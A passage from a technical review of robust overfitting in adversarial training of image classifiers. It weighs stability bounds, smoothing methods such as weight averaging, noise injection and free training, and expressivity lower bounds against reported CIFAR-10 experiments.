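The formula also doesn't match the timing of robust overfitting. T* is proportional to 1/α, so a smaller step size α should delay overfitting, yet on CIFAR-10 overfitting usually begins soon after the step size drops tenfold.

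### The experiments with a fixed step size

To match the theory more closely, Xiao and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, at a fixed step size of 0.01. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with PGD attacks at ℓ∞ radii of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 out of 255.

While robust test accuracy was falling, the gap was much larger than the remaining robust training error. This is consistent with a formula in which the attack term eventually dominates.

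Xiao and colleagues report that the decline was close to linear in T at a radius of 2/255 and closer to √T at large radii, which they take as agreement with their two bounds. The agreement is loose at best, because they read the rates off the curves and report no error bars, and the theory does not explain why the rate should change with ε. They leave that relation as an open problem. The change is even harder to explain for convex losses, where the sharper bound lets the attack's contribution grow no faster than √T at any radius. Accuracy also lies between 0 and 100% and need not follow the growth of a bound on the loss. The faster decline at larger radii is better supported, at least up to 10/255.

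### Cyclic step sizes and weight averaging

The bound depends on the step-size schedule only through the sum Σαₜ. A cyclic schedule raises the step size linearly from zero to a peak and then lowers it linearly back to zero. If the peak is 2α, the steps add up to αT, the same as with a constant step size of α, so the cyclic shape alone does not improve the bound. Cyclic schedules usually need fewer steps to reach a good training loss, so Xiao and colleagues regard them as another form of early stopping.

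Stochastic weight averaging uses the average of the parameters along the run instead of the final parameters. For this average, Xiao and colleagues prove

expected gap ≤ (Lη/2 + L²/n) Σαₜ,

half the original bound, while the bound on the optimization error stays the same. The reason is that an update at step t affects only the parameters from step t onwards. It enters the average with a weight of about 1 − t/T, and these weights average one half.

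The halving holds only for a constant step size, with a correction that vanishes for long runs. Large steps that come early carry more than average weight, so with the schedule of Rice and colleagues the factor is about 0.73 instead of 0.5. Averaging only the second half of a run with constant steps gives a factor of 0.75.

Halving the bound delays the best stopping time by a factor of √2 but does not remove the increase after it. In the worked example, halving reduces the attack term from 49 to about 25. This result gives some support to weight averaging in adversarial training, but it is too weak to explain any large benefit.

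### More data does not help the bound

Tian and Mao object that the bound does not vanish as the sample grows. At a fixed number of steps, the attack term does not depend on the sample size. At a fixed number of epochs, it grows with the sample, because a larger dataset needs proportionally more steps. In the worked example, a dataset ten times as large would raise the attack term from 49 to about 490 and leave the data term at 0.03.

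In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) see this as an explanation rather than a defect. They attribute robust overfitting to the εT^q term in the non-convex bound, and the need for more data to the T^q/n term. On their reading, robust test error can increase with T even with infinitely many training examples.

At fixed T, the expected gap goes to zero as n grows, even though the attack term in the bound does not. In T steps with one example each, SGD draws the replaced example with probability at most T/n, and if it never does, the two runs are identical. For a loss between 0 and B, the expected gap is therefore at most BT/n, with or without an attacker. The attack term fails to shrink partly because the proof adds αη at every shared step, including those before the two runs diverge.

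This simple argument gives no useful bound after the first epoch, because T then exceeds n and BT/n exceeds B. Adversarial training usually runs for many epochs, so the objection remains. The sharper attack term does not resolve the objection either, because that term contains no n.

### A bound that depends on the data

Uniform stability takes the worst case over all training sets and test examples, but the proof that it bounds the gap uses only an average over random training sets and a random replacement example. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, bound this average, which they call on-average stability. Their main results cover a single pass over the data, so T ≤ n.

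Wang, Liu and Gao change how the proof treats the training step on which the two runs see different examples. Uniform stability allows each run to move by αL on that step, the most that any gradient permits. They instead use the average gradient length, which they split into noise and the gradient of the test loss. Let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of the stochastic gradients, and r the initial adversarial test loss minus its lowest possible value. Following the gradient of the test loss lowers that loss, which cannot fall by more than r in total, so this gradient cannot stay large for long. The noise and the jumps η add corrections.

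For a convex loss and a constant step size, the result is

expected gap ≤ LηαT + (2LαT/n)(σ + √2·σ + 2√(ηL)) + 4L√(αrT)/n.

σ and r, which depend on the data and the starting point, partly replace the largest gradient length L. The part of the bound divided by n is smaller when the gradients vary little between examples and training starts from a model with low adversarial test loss.

However, the attack term LηαT is unchanged. For one pass of 50,000 single-example steps with α = 0.01, L = L_z = 1 and ε = 8/255, and assuming σ = 0.1 and r = 1, the part divided by n is about 0.017, compared with 0.020 in the bound of Xiao and colleagues, while the attack term is about 31 in both. With σ = 1, the new expression is about three times as large as the old, so the statement that it is never worse holds only up to constant factors.

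The non-convex version replaces β, the worst curvature anywhere, with a quantity κ that is never larger than β. It also replaces B, the upper limit on the test loss, with the actual test loss at the end of training. Apart from logarithmic factors, κ depends on the average curvature at the starting point, plus corrections for ε, σ and r, so a starting point with low curvature should lead to a smaller gap. However, the theorem requires tiny steps of size c/t. For β = 1 and T = 50,000, c can be at most about 0.001, and all the steps of the pass add up to only 0.012, compared with 3.9 for a single epoch of 391 steps at 0.01.

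For T ≈ n, Wang, Liu and Gao state that this bound shrinks like n^(−1/(1+cκ)). That holds without an attacker. With a fixed ε > 0, the bound also contains the factor

(2cL² + ncηL)^(1/(1+cκ)),

which grows like n^(1/(1+cκ)) and cancels the decrease. Neither version meets the objection about sample size.

Wang, Liu and Gao trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet with perturbation radii ε from 0 to 8/255. The robust generalization gap increased with ε and was already large at 2/255. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the gap grew throughout training, but robust test accuracy improved for the first 100 epochs and fell only after the first drop in the learning rate.

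Some poisoning attacks add small changes to the training images so that a network trained on them loses its robustness on ordinary images. To test the role of the data, Wang, Liu and Gao applied such attacks to the training and test images together, so that both came from the same altered distribution. On CIFAR-10, with a training radius of 4/255 and a poisoning radius of 8/255, several of these attacks made the gap considerably smaller. On CIFAR-100, stronger versions of one attack narrowed it further but also lowered robust test accuracy, so a small gap does not mean that a network is robust.

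A uniform bound cannot reflect this effect because its constants cover the worst possible input and so are the same for clean and poisoned data. The experiments therefore support including the data distribution in the theory. They test the formula less well, because Wang, Liu and Gao do not report measured values of σ, r or the curvature, and do not compare different starting points. Tian and Mao obtain bounds that vanish as n grows, under conditions on how far the computed perturbation moves when the parameters change.

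## Does a smoother attack or a more stable optimizer prevent robust overfitting?

If kinks in the adversarial loss cause robust overfitting, smoothing them out should prevent it. Several groups have tried this by changing either the training attack or the optimizer. These experiments test the stability theories more directly than comparing a bound with a learning curve does.

A method can succeed in three ways. It can narrow the robust generalization gap merely by fitting the training images less well. It can keep robust test error from rising late in training, which early stopping already does. Or it can lower the minimum robust test error reached during training, and only this improves on early stopping.

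### A bound that depends on the attack

The stability bound of Xiao and colleagues depends on the gradient jump η, which is proportional to the perturbation radius ε. Tian and Mao object that every rule for perturbing inputs within that radius has the same η, however weak or smooth the rule. The bound therefore cannot explain why different attacks lead to different gaps.

Tian and Mao separate two perturbation rules that earlier analyses treated as one: π, which is used during training, and J, which is used afterwards to measure the loss on both training and test images. J can be the exact worst case, PGD, or no perturbation.

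Let π(x; θ) be the perturbed version of input x that the attack computes for parameters θ. The expansiveness of π at scale c is the largest value of

‖π(x; θ) − π(x; θ′)‖₂ / ‖θ − θ′‖₂

over all inputs and all pairs of parameters more than c apart. It measures how far the computed perturbation can move when the parameters move a little.

Suppose two training runs at distance δ reach a shared example. As in the derivation of η, their gradients differ by at most βδ plus L_z times the distance between the two perturbed inputs. Tian and Mao bound that distance by ρδ instead of 2ε, where ρ is the expansiveness of π. A shared example then multiplies the distance by at most 1 + α(β + L_zρ), and it cannot separate runs that are still identical. Only the differing example can do that, and it adds 2αL/n on average. With a constant step size α ≤ 1/β, T steps give

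expected distance ≤ (2L/(nb)) · [(1 + αb)^T − 1], where b = β + L_zρ.

For fixed T and ρ, this bound falls as 1/n, which addresses the objection that the earlier bound did not improve with more data. But it grows exponentially in T. With n = 50,000, α = 0.01 and all other constants equal to 1, the bound on the distance passes 1 after about 550 steps, or one and a half epochs of 391 steps. Even with no attacker (ρ = 0), it passes 1 within three epochs.

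For a convex loss, b no longer depends on β, and the bound approaches the linear bound for standard training as ρ goes to zero. But the bound is useful only when ρ is very small. In the same example, it stays below 1 for 200 epochs only if ρ is at most about 0.0065. If the loss is strongly convex with curvature γ₀ and ρ is below γ₀/(2L_z), the distance is at most 4L/(n(γ₀ − 2L_zρ)) for any number of steps.

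### Why the sign function breaks the condition

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If a tiny change in the parameters moves a pixel's gradient from −0.000001 to 0.000001, a PGD step of 2 levels moves the pixel up instead of down, a difference of 4 levels. After several steps, the two versions of the pixel can be at opposite ends of the allowed range, 16 levels apart at a radius of 8/255. The ratio in the definition of expansiveness can therefore grow without limit as the two sets of parameters get closer.

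The scale c keeps the expansiveness ρ finite. In the proof, c is the smallest non-zero distance between the two runs during training. Two perturbed versions of the same CIFAR-10 image at this radius are at most 2ε√d ≈ 3.5 apart, so ρ is at most 3.5/c, or 350 if c is 0.01. The 1/n rate also requires that c does not shrink as n grows.

Replacing the sign with a smooth function G changes this. If G is Lipschitz with constant k, and the input gradient is Lipschitz with constant 1 in both the input and the parameters, ten attack steps of size a have an expansiveness of at most (1 + ak)¹⁰ − 1. Tian and Mao use G(x) = tanh(kx), which approaches the sign function as k grows. With a = 2/255, this bound is 0.08 for k = 1, 1.1 for k = 10 and about 330 for k = 100.

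Tian and Mao's bound on the gap also depends on the evaluation attack J. The bound is the distance between the runs times (L + L_xρ(J)), plus a term for runs that end up extremely close together. Here L_x is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the input, and ρ(J) is the expansiveness of J. If J is sign-based PGD, ρ(J) is unbounded at small scales, and the bound tends to a constant as n grows. That constant can be as large as 2ε√d·L_x, or 3.5 for L_x = 1.

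This difficulty comes from measuring robustness with PGD. If J is the exact worst case, the measured loss is the adversarial loss, which is L-Lipschitz in the parameters without any further condition on J. The gap is at most L times the distance between the runs, so training with a smooth attack gives a gap of order 1/n even against the strongest attack.

The test error can still be large because a smooth attack cannot always be the worst attack. In the one-parameter logistic classifier, the worst shift jumps as w crosses zero. An attack that changes continuously with w must instead pass through shifts near zero, which do almost no harm.

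### Replacing the sign function

Tian and Mao trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten attack steps and a radius of 8/255, varying k in tanh(kx) from 1 to 100,000. Test error under the training attack rose after the first learning-rate drop with k = 100,000, as in the experiment of Rice and colleagues, but not with k = 10. The gap between training and test error narrowed as k decreased, whether they measured it with the training attack, with sign-based PGD or on clean images. The trends were similar on SVHN and CIFAR-100. When they used the raw gradient as the attack step, the gap stayed small throughout training.

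However, the networks trained with small k or the raw gradient were not robust in the usual sense, because sign-based PGD still fooled them on many of their own training images. Training with the smoother attacks prevented the late rise when models were tested against those same, weaker attacks, but it did not produce a more robust model than early stopping did.

The result is also hard to interpret because these attacks are weak. Tian and Mao used an attack step of 2/255 in every variant. Suppose the loss gradient has size 0.01 at every pixel value, which is enough for an attacker with radius 8/255 to raise the loss by about 1. Ten sign steps can move each pixel value by the full 8 levels, while ten steps with k = 10 move it by about 2 levels and ten raw-gradient steps by 0.2. Training against such small changes resembles standard training, where robust overfitting hardly occurs anyway.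 A better test would enlarge the smooth attack's steps until it was as strong on the training images as sign-based PGD.

A second set of experiments used the direction of steepest ascent under different norms. For p = ∞, this direction is the sign of the gradient. For p = 2, it is the gradient divided by its length, and for p = 1, the attack changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient. All variants stayed within the same ℓ∞ radius. Nearly all variants with p ≥ 1.3 led to gaps above 30 points. Test error rose late in training for p = 2 and p = 6, but not for p = 1.

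Tian and Mao explain this with a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the step direction. If every entry of the gradient has size at least r, the constant is at least 1/(r·d^(1/p)), and this bound grows by a factor of 3,072 from p = 1 to p = ∞. But they also chose larger steps for smaller p, so that the p-norm balls of possible steps had equal volume, which makes the step at p = 1 about 1,100 times as long as at p = ∞. Expansiveness depends on the product of step size and Lipschitz constant, and the lower bound on this product grows by a factor of only 2.7.

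A simpler explanation for the success of p = 1 is that ten steps can change at most ten of the 3,072 pixel values. The result for p = 2 is more informative, because that attack divides the gradient by its length instead of using the sign function, and the network still overfitted. Robust overfitting therefore doesn't require the sign function, though the sign function may make it worse.

Tian and Mao acknowledge that an upper bound may not adequately explain poor generalization, but they regard their experiments as evidence that the bound captures the cause of robust overfitting. The experiments show that the choice of attack matters, which the bound with η could not explain, but they do not separate the effect of the attack's smoothness from that of its strength.

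### Smoothing the training loss

A different approach keeps the strong attack and changes the optimizer. In their paper of 2024, Xiao and colleagues use the Moreau envelope, a standard way to smooth a function without moving its minimum. Let R(w) be the average adversarial loss on the training set. For a second set of parameters u and a penalty weight λ > 0, the envelope is

M(u) = min over w of [R(w) + (λ/2)‖w − u‖²].

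For R(w) = |w|, for example, the envelope is λu²/2 when |u| ≤ 1/λ and |u| − 1/(2λ) elsewhere. It replaces the kink at zero with a parabola and keeps the minimum at zero.

If w(u) is the value of w that attains the minimum, the gradient of the envelope is λ(u − w(u)). An optimizer can therefore follow this gradient without differentiating through the inner minimization. The algorithm keeps both sets of parameters and repeats two stages:

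1. With u fixed, run N steps of SGD on the adversarial loss plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w − u‖², starting from the current w.
2. Move u towards the resulting w, by setting u ← τu + (1 − τ)w with τ = 1 − αλ.

In practice the first stage can be one ordinary epoch, so the method takes about as much computation as standard adversarial training. The experiments use τ = (t − 1)/t in round t, so u is the plain average of the parameters at the end of each epoch.

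### How the ε term disappears

Suppose first that R is convex and the first stage finds w(u) exactly. The penalty makes the inner problem strongly convex with curvature λ. Replacing one training example changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n, so it moves the minimizer by at most 2L/(nλ). This argument does not need a smooth loss.

The second stage is gradient descent on M, which is convex and smooth with constant λ. On the same training set, a step with α ≤ 1/λ cannot push two values of u further apart. On training sets that differ in one example, the gradients of M at the same u differ by at most λ · 2L/(nλ) = 2L/n. Each step thus adds at most 2Lα/n to the distance between the runs, and

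expected gap ≤ (2L²/n) Σαₜ.

This has the same form as the bound for standard training. The worst perturbation can still jump, but the jump no longer affects the bound, because the proof compares exact minimizers instead of individual SGD steps.

But SGD does not find the minimizer exactly. If its result is a distance e away, the bound gains the term 2LλeΣαₜ. After N steps of SGD with suitable step sizes, e is of order 1/√N for an inner problem of this kind. Making e as small as 1/(λn) therefore takes around n² steps, far more than the 391 steps in an epoch. With about n inner steps, the extra term would still shrink with more data, but only at a rate of 1/√n. So the bound without an ε term does not apply to the algorithm as Xiao and colleagues ran it.

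They also extend the result beyond convex losses. If the ordinary loss is smooth in the parameters, the adversarial loss may curve downwards, but by at most l. Adding a penalty with λ > l makes the inner problem strongly convex again. With step sizes that shrink like 1/t, the gap is of order T^q/n for some q below 1, provided the inner stage is accurate enough.

### What the robust accuracies show

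Xiao and colleagues report that robust test accuracy no longer declined on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, under a schedule that caused robust overfitting with ordinary SGD. They also tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Some runs used TRADES, a loss that combines the error on the clean image with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Others added images labelled by a model rather than by people. The table gives robust test accuracy in per cent.

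| Training loss and data | SGD | Moreau-envelope method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 50.80 | 51.66 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial loss, extra images | 58.41 | 59.14 | 0.73 |
| TRADES | 51.91 | 55.23 | 3.32 |
| TRADES, extra images | 59.45 | 62.76 | 3.31 |

Xiao and colleagues took the SGD figures from another group's work and do not say whether they come from the best or the final checkpoint. They are probably close to the best-checkpoint figures, because Rice and colleagues' fully trained network of the same kind had a robust accuracy of only 48.6% under PGD, and AutoAttack would have lowered that further. If so, the method stops the decline and also raises peak robust accuracy, by a little under one point for the usual adversarial loss and about three points for TRADES.

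The method improves accuracy by nearly the same amount with and without extra images. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for a bound with two separate terms, one for robust overfitting and one for sample size. The result is consistent with such a bound, but additive accuracy gains on one dataset are weak evidence for the form of an upper bound on the loss. The theory also doesn't explain why the method helps TRADES so much more.

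The paper's own ablations suggest that the envelope contributes little. With λ = 0, the method becomes stochastic weight averaging, which has no comparable guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with TRADES, λ = 0 gave a robust accuracy of 63.17%, while eleven positive values from 0.00001 to 100,000 gave between 62.40% and 63.86%, with no trend. The runs with the largest values must have used smaller steps or treated the penalty differently, because at a learning rate of 0.1, a plain SGD step on a penalty with λ = 100,000 would multiply the distance between w and u by about 10,000.

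Averaging, by contrast, improved robust accuracy substantially. With a constant τ, accuracy rose from 56.86% at τ = 0 to 58.34% at 0.5, 62.57% at 0.9 and 63.17% at 0.995. Setting τ = 0 gives the proximal point method, which performed much like SGD even though it has the same stability guarantee for convex losses as the full algorithm. The experiments are therefore good evidence that averaging parameters helps, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps because the kinks are smoothed.

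### Adding noise

Xing and colleagues proposed a simpler way to avoid the kinks. Before each training step, their algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the parameters and the input. It then computes the attack and the gradient at the noisy point and applies the update to the original parameters.

The logistic classifier shows why this might help. The slopes at the two runs, w = −0.01 and w = 0.01, differ by about ε because the kink lies between them. If we add the same noise, with standard deviation 0.1, to both runs, the kink stays between them only when the noise is smaller than 0.01 in size, which happens about 8% of the time. The kink's average contribution to the difference in slopes therefore falls to about 0.08ε.

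Xing and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, with Gaussian inputs. Let P be the probability that the noisy point lies too close to a kink. With an exact attack and small enough steps, the distance between the runs is of order

(√P + 1/√n) α√T + (P + 1/n) αT.

The α√T term from the theory of non-smooth losses is now multiplied by a factor that can go to zero as n grows, if the noise level is well chosen. But the condition on the step size is restrictive, because the steps must be smaller the closer the proof allows the noisy point to come to a kink, and this distance must shrink for P to vanish.

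In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Xing and colleagues treated random image cropping and flipping as input noise and let the network learn how much noise to add to its parameters. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent after 100 epochs, averaged over five runs.

| Attack and method | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5, no noise | 97.2 | 55.5 | 41.7 |
| ℓ2, 0.5, cropping and flipping | 72.5 | 52.7 | 19.8 |
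| ℓ2, 0.5, with parameter noise as well | 69.3 | 54.7 | 14.6 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255, no noise | 75.5 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255, cropping and flipping | 50.5 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255, with parameter noise as well | 47.9 | 37.6 | 10.3 |

Cropping and flipping more than halved the gap in both cases while slightly lowering test accuracy. Parameter noise then narrowed it by another 4 to 5 points, mostly by reducing training accuracy. Noise helped more with TRADES under the ℓ2 attack, where test accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.5%. Xing and colleagues say they wanted to reduce the gap, not to improve test performance. Since they compare final models, the results do not show whether noise raised peak test accuracy or only limited the later decline.

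### Free adversarial training

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) introduced a method designed to save computing time by using each gradient computation to update the parameters and the perturbation together. PGD training computes separate gradients for the attack and the parameters. The free method repeats the joint update m times on each batch before moving to the next, and it divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates the same.

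Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, argue that these simultaneous updates also make training more stable. They assume a smooth loss between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 attack and shrinking step sizes c/t, but neither convexity in the parameters nor concavity in the perturbation. For training with an exact attack, their bound on the gap is of order (T/n)^(q/(q+1)) with q = βc. It does not vanish if T grows in proportion to n. For free training it is of order

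T^(q′/(q′+1))/n, with q′ = βc(1 + βc/m + aεψβ)^(m−1),

where a sets the size of the attack step and 1/ψ is a lower bound on the length of the input gradient. This second bound does vanish when T grows in proportion to n. The condition on the gradient plays the same role as bounded expansiveness. The attack divides the gradient by its length, and the result can turn abruptly only when the gradient is close to zero.

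Cheng and colleagues found that the gradient length stayed above a value on the order of 0.001 during training, which suggests a ψ of about 1,000. With β = c = 1, a = ε = 0.5 and m = 4, q′ is about 16 million. The exponent is then almost 1, and the bound reduces to the number of distinct passes through the data, which is uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

Nevertheless, the experiments show a large effect. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. "Fast" training uses one attack step from a random start, and the number after "free" is m.

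| Method | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| Fast | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| Free, 2 | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 |
| Free, 4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 |
| Free, 8 | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 |
| Free, 10 | 52.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 |

Free training with m = 8 beat fully trained PGD by 4.5 points on test images, but it probably does not beat early stopping. Rice and colleagues used held-out images to choose the checkpoint and reached about 53% robust accuracy with a small residual network at the same radius. The set-ups differ, and Cheng and colleagues' main comparison does not include an early-stopped PGD model.

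Free training also fits the training images much less well. With m = 8, 200 epochs' worth of updates amount to only 25 distinct passes through the data. This lighter training, rather than the simultaneous updates, may explain part of the reduction in the gap. The run with m = 2 has a small gap too, but its test accuracy is the worst in the table.

A comparison at equal training accuracy would be more informative. Xing and colleagues made one for a different pair of methods. At training accuracies of 70 to 80%, they found that one-step attacks could leave a much larger gap than five-step PGD, so a weaker training attack does not always help. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Federated Adversarial Learning*, however, studies models trained jointly on data held by several parties and derives bounds in which stronger attacks can worsen generalization.

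Cheng and colleagues also combined the free method with TRADES. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, the gap under the ℓ∞ attack fell from 35.3 to 11.4 points, but test accuracy hardly changed (50.4% to 49.8%). Under the ℓ2 attack, test accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.2%, and on CIFAR-100 from 35.6% to 40.0%. It is again unclear whether early stopping would have achieved the same gains.

### Wide networks with one hidden layer

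Most of these guarantees are strongest for convex losses, which neural networks do not have. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) narrows this gap for networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and a logistic loss. Training changes only the hidden layer, and the output weights stay fixed at size 1/√W, where W is the number of hidden units.

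Their main observation is that the adversarial loss of such a network is almost convex. Its downward curvature is at most HC²/√W, where H measures the curvature of the activation function and C is the largest length of an input. This holds for any data distribution and any set of allowed perturbations. If W is at least H²C⁴α²(T + 1)², the curvature is too small to matter over T steps of gradient descent. With an exact attack, the distance between two runs is then of order

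C(α√T + αT/n),

as in the non-smooth convex theory.

The required width is large, at about 600,000 hidden units for H = C = 1, α = 0.01 and 78,200 steps. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 55, which would raise the required width to several trillion units. Zhang and colleagues suggest reading the condition as a limit on training time instead. The condition would then allow a network with 10,000 hidden units, H = C = 1 and α = 0.01 to train for about 10,000 steps, or 26 epochs.

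They also bound the robust test loss itself. With a step size proportional to 1/√T and a sufficiently accurate attack, at least one of the networks reached during training has an expected robust test loss of at most 1.1 times that of any fixed comparison network, plus terms of order 1/√T. One of these terms grows with the squared distance between the comparison network and the starting point. Early stopping can therefore work well if a robust network lies near the initialization. The result does not show that the test loss rises afterwards. Like the bound of Xing and colleagues, the stability bound does not contain ε.

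Zhang and colleagues then apply the Moreau envelope to the same networks. If the inner minimization is exact, the term α√T disappears and the distance between the runs is of order CαT/n, even with a constant step size. But their guarantee for the best network reached during training has the same form as before, with terms of order 1/√T. In this theory, smoothing makes long training safer but does not guarantee that the best network will be more robust.

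## Does robust classification need far larger networks?

Unlike stability theories, which depend on the training algorithm, expressivity theories concern whether any network of a given size could classify new images correctly under attack. If no network of practical size can, then any such network that robustly fits its training images will have a large robust generalization gap.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) give the best-known argument of this kind in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They prove that a network with about nd parameters can robustly fit n training points in d dimensions, but that for some data, low robust test error requires exponentially many parameters in d. They conjecture that this gap, rather than faults in the training algorithms, explains the poor robust test accuracy of deep networks.

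This section assumes that points of different classes are at least 2s apart in the norm that limits the attacker. If two such points were closer than 2ε, where ε is the attack radius, the attacker could move both to the same place, and no classifier could be right about both. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. That is 54 pixel levels, so s is about 27 levels, well above the usual ε of 8.

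With such a distance, a robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest point. The open question is how many parameters a network needs to approximate it.

### Fitting the training images

For radii ε below s/2, Li and colleagues build one small subnetwork for each positive training example. The subnetwork approximates the distance from the input to that example and converts it into a value above 3/4 within distance ε and below 1/(2n) beyond a somewhat larger distance. The full network adds these values, multiplies the sum by 4 and subtracts 5/2.

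Near a positive example, the output is more than 4 · 3/4 − 5/2 = 1/2. Near a negative example, at most n values contribute, each below 1/(2n), so the output is less than 4 · 1/2 − 5/2 = −1/2. The sign is therefore correct for every allowed perturbation of every training example. Each subnetwork needs about d parameters, so the total is about nd, ignoring logarithmic factors.

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. The Wide ResNets that fit its training images almost perfectly under attack have a few tens of millions of parameters, so nd parameters are enough but not necessary.

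Li and colleagues also give a lower bound of order √(nd), or about 12,400 for CIFAR-10, but do not say for which radii it holds. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, could prove it under ℓ2 attacks only for ε above s√(1 − 1/d), or more than 99.98% of s at d = 3,072. For smaller radii, they prove that if n is larger than d, some datasets require at least (ε/s)²d units in the first hidden layer. At ε = 0.3s, that is 277 units and about 850,000 weights.

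Kim and colleagues show that, for extremely small radii, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, about √n. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) relates the radius to network width and shows that a width of about log n is enough when ε is below s/√d. The network size needed to fit the training set robustly thus depends strongly on the radius, but none of these bounds is exponential in d.

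### VC dimension

The lower bounds for new images come from counting labellings. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points + or −, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

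A ReLU network with W parameters and L layers has VC dimension at most of order WL·log W. Since L is at most W, a network needs at least about √m parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to produce every labelling of m points.

### Hiding the labels in a tiny shift

Li and colleagues first prove that some separated classes need about (2s)^(−d/2) parameters even without an attacker, so a distance between the classes does not by itself make ordinary classification easy. To isolate the attacker's effect, they then consider classes that a hyperplane separates. A linear classifier with d + 1 parameters classifies such data without error, and an efficient algorithm can learn a good one from a number of examples proportional to d.

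The construction for ℓ∞ attacks starts from a grid. Let K be 1/(2s), rounded down. Each of the first d − 1 coordinates takes one of the values 1/K, 2/K, …, 1, which gives K^(d−1) grid points. Each grid point then receives an arbitrary label, + or −. The last coordinate is 1/2 + t for a positive point and 1/2 − t for a negative one, where t is a shift smaller than the attack radius ε. Here is the case d = 2, K = 4, with the labels +, −, −, +:

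```
x₂ = 1/2 + t      ●                          ●
x₂ = 1/2          ----------------------------
x₂ = 1/2 − t               ○        ○
x₁               1/4      1/2      3/4       1
```

Without an attacker, the horizontal line at x₂ = 1/2 separates the two classes. The classes are also far apart, because neighbouring grid points differ by 1/4 in the first coordinate.

The attacker can remove the shift by moving every point onto the horizontal line. A slightly larger move takes each point across the line, so the linear classifier fails on all four. A robust classifier has to determine the label from x₁ alone, so its boundary must pass below the first point, above the second and third, and below the fourth.

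A small network can represent such a winding boundary in two dimensions, where the boundary has to go around at most K points. In d dimensions there are K^(d−1) points, and their labels can follow any pattern. The robust classifier has to store the whole pattern, which the clean classifier doesn't need.

### Counting the labellings

Suppose that for every labelling of the grid, some network with at most M parameters has zero robust error. These networks may have different architectures, but the VC bound applies to a single architecture. Li and colleagues therefore use an enveloping network, with M − 1 hidden layers of M units each. Setting some of its weights to zero can turn it into any of the smaller networks. It has at most about M³ parameters.

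By choosing those parameters, one can produce every labelling of the K^(d−1) grid points on the hyperplane x_d = 1/2. The VC dimension of the enveloping network is therefore at least K^(d−1). With W = M³, it is also at most about W² = M⁶, apart from logarithms. It follows that

M ≥ K^((d−1)/6), up to constants and logarithms.

The exponent can be raised. The enveloping network has only about M layers, so WL is about M⁴, and the same argument gives K^((d−1)/4).

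A network need not be perfect to count as robust, so the full proof allows it to fail on 10% of the points. Write G for the number of grid points K^(d−1), and consider subsets of V = G/2 points together with their labels. For each labelling of the grid, a network that is right on 0.9G points is right on every V-point subset of them. Each labelled subset is compatible with 2^(G−V) labellings of the grid, so the count must divide by that number. Averaging over all possible subsets then shows that on at least one of them the enveloping network produces at least

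(2 · (0.9G − V)/(G − V))^V = 1.6^V

different labellings. A class with VC dimension v can produce at most (eV/v)^v labellings of V points. If v were only V/10, this would be about 1.39^V, which is too few. The VC dimension is thus at least V/10 = G/20, and the exponential bound survives with a different constant.

The measured distance of 0.212 between CIFAR-10 classes gives K = 4. The table shows what the bound then requires, leaving constants aside.

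| Input dimension d | Grid points, 4^(d−1) | Parameters, 4^((d−1)/6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 11 | about 1 million | 10 |
| 101 | about 10^60 | about 10^10 |
| 3,072 | about 10^1849 | about 10^308 |

For a CIFAR-10 image, no computer could store such a network. Li and colleagues extend the result to any family of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, which includes networks with sigmoid activations.

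The bound holds for every positive radius ε below s because the shift t can be made smaller than any such radius. For a fixed dataset, however, t is fixed, and the linear classifier is robust once ε falls below t. The theorem therefore does not explain why the robust generalization gap of real networks shrinks as ε goes to zero. The stability bound of Xing and colleagues has the same weakness.

### Data with few intrinsic dimensions

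Researchers often model images as lying near a manifold, a curved surface whose dimension k is far smaller than the number of pixel values d. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) quotes measured values of k slightly above 10 for MNIST's handwritten digits and about 40 for ImageNet, so 30 is plausible for CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues prove two bounds for such data under ℓ∞ attacks. Their upper bound on the required size is of order ((s − ε)/√d)^(−k′), where k′ is proportional to k·log d. Their lower bound is of order

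(2s√(d/k))^(−k/2).

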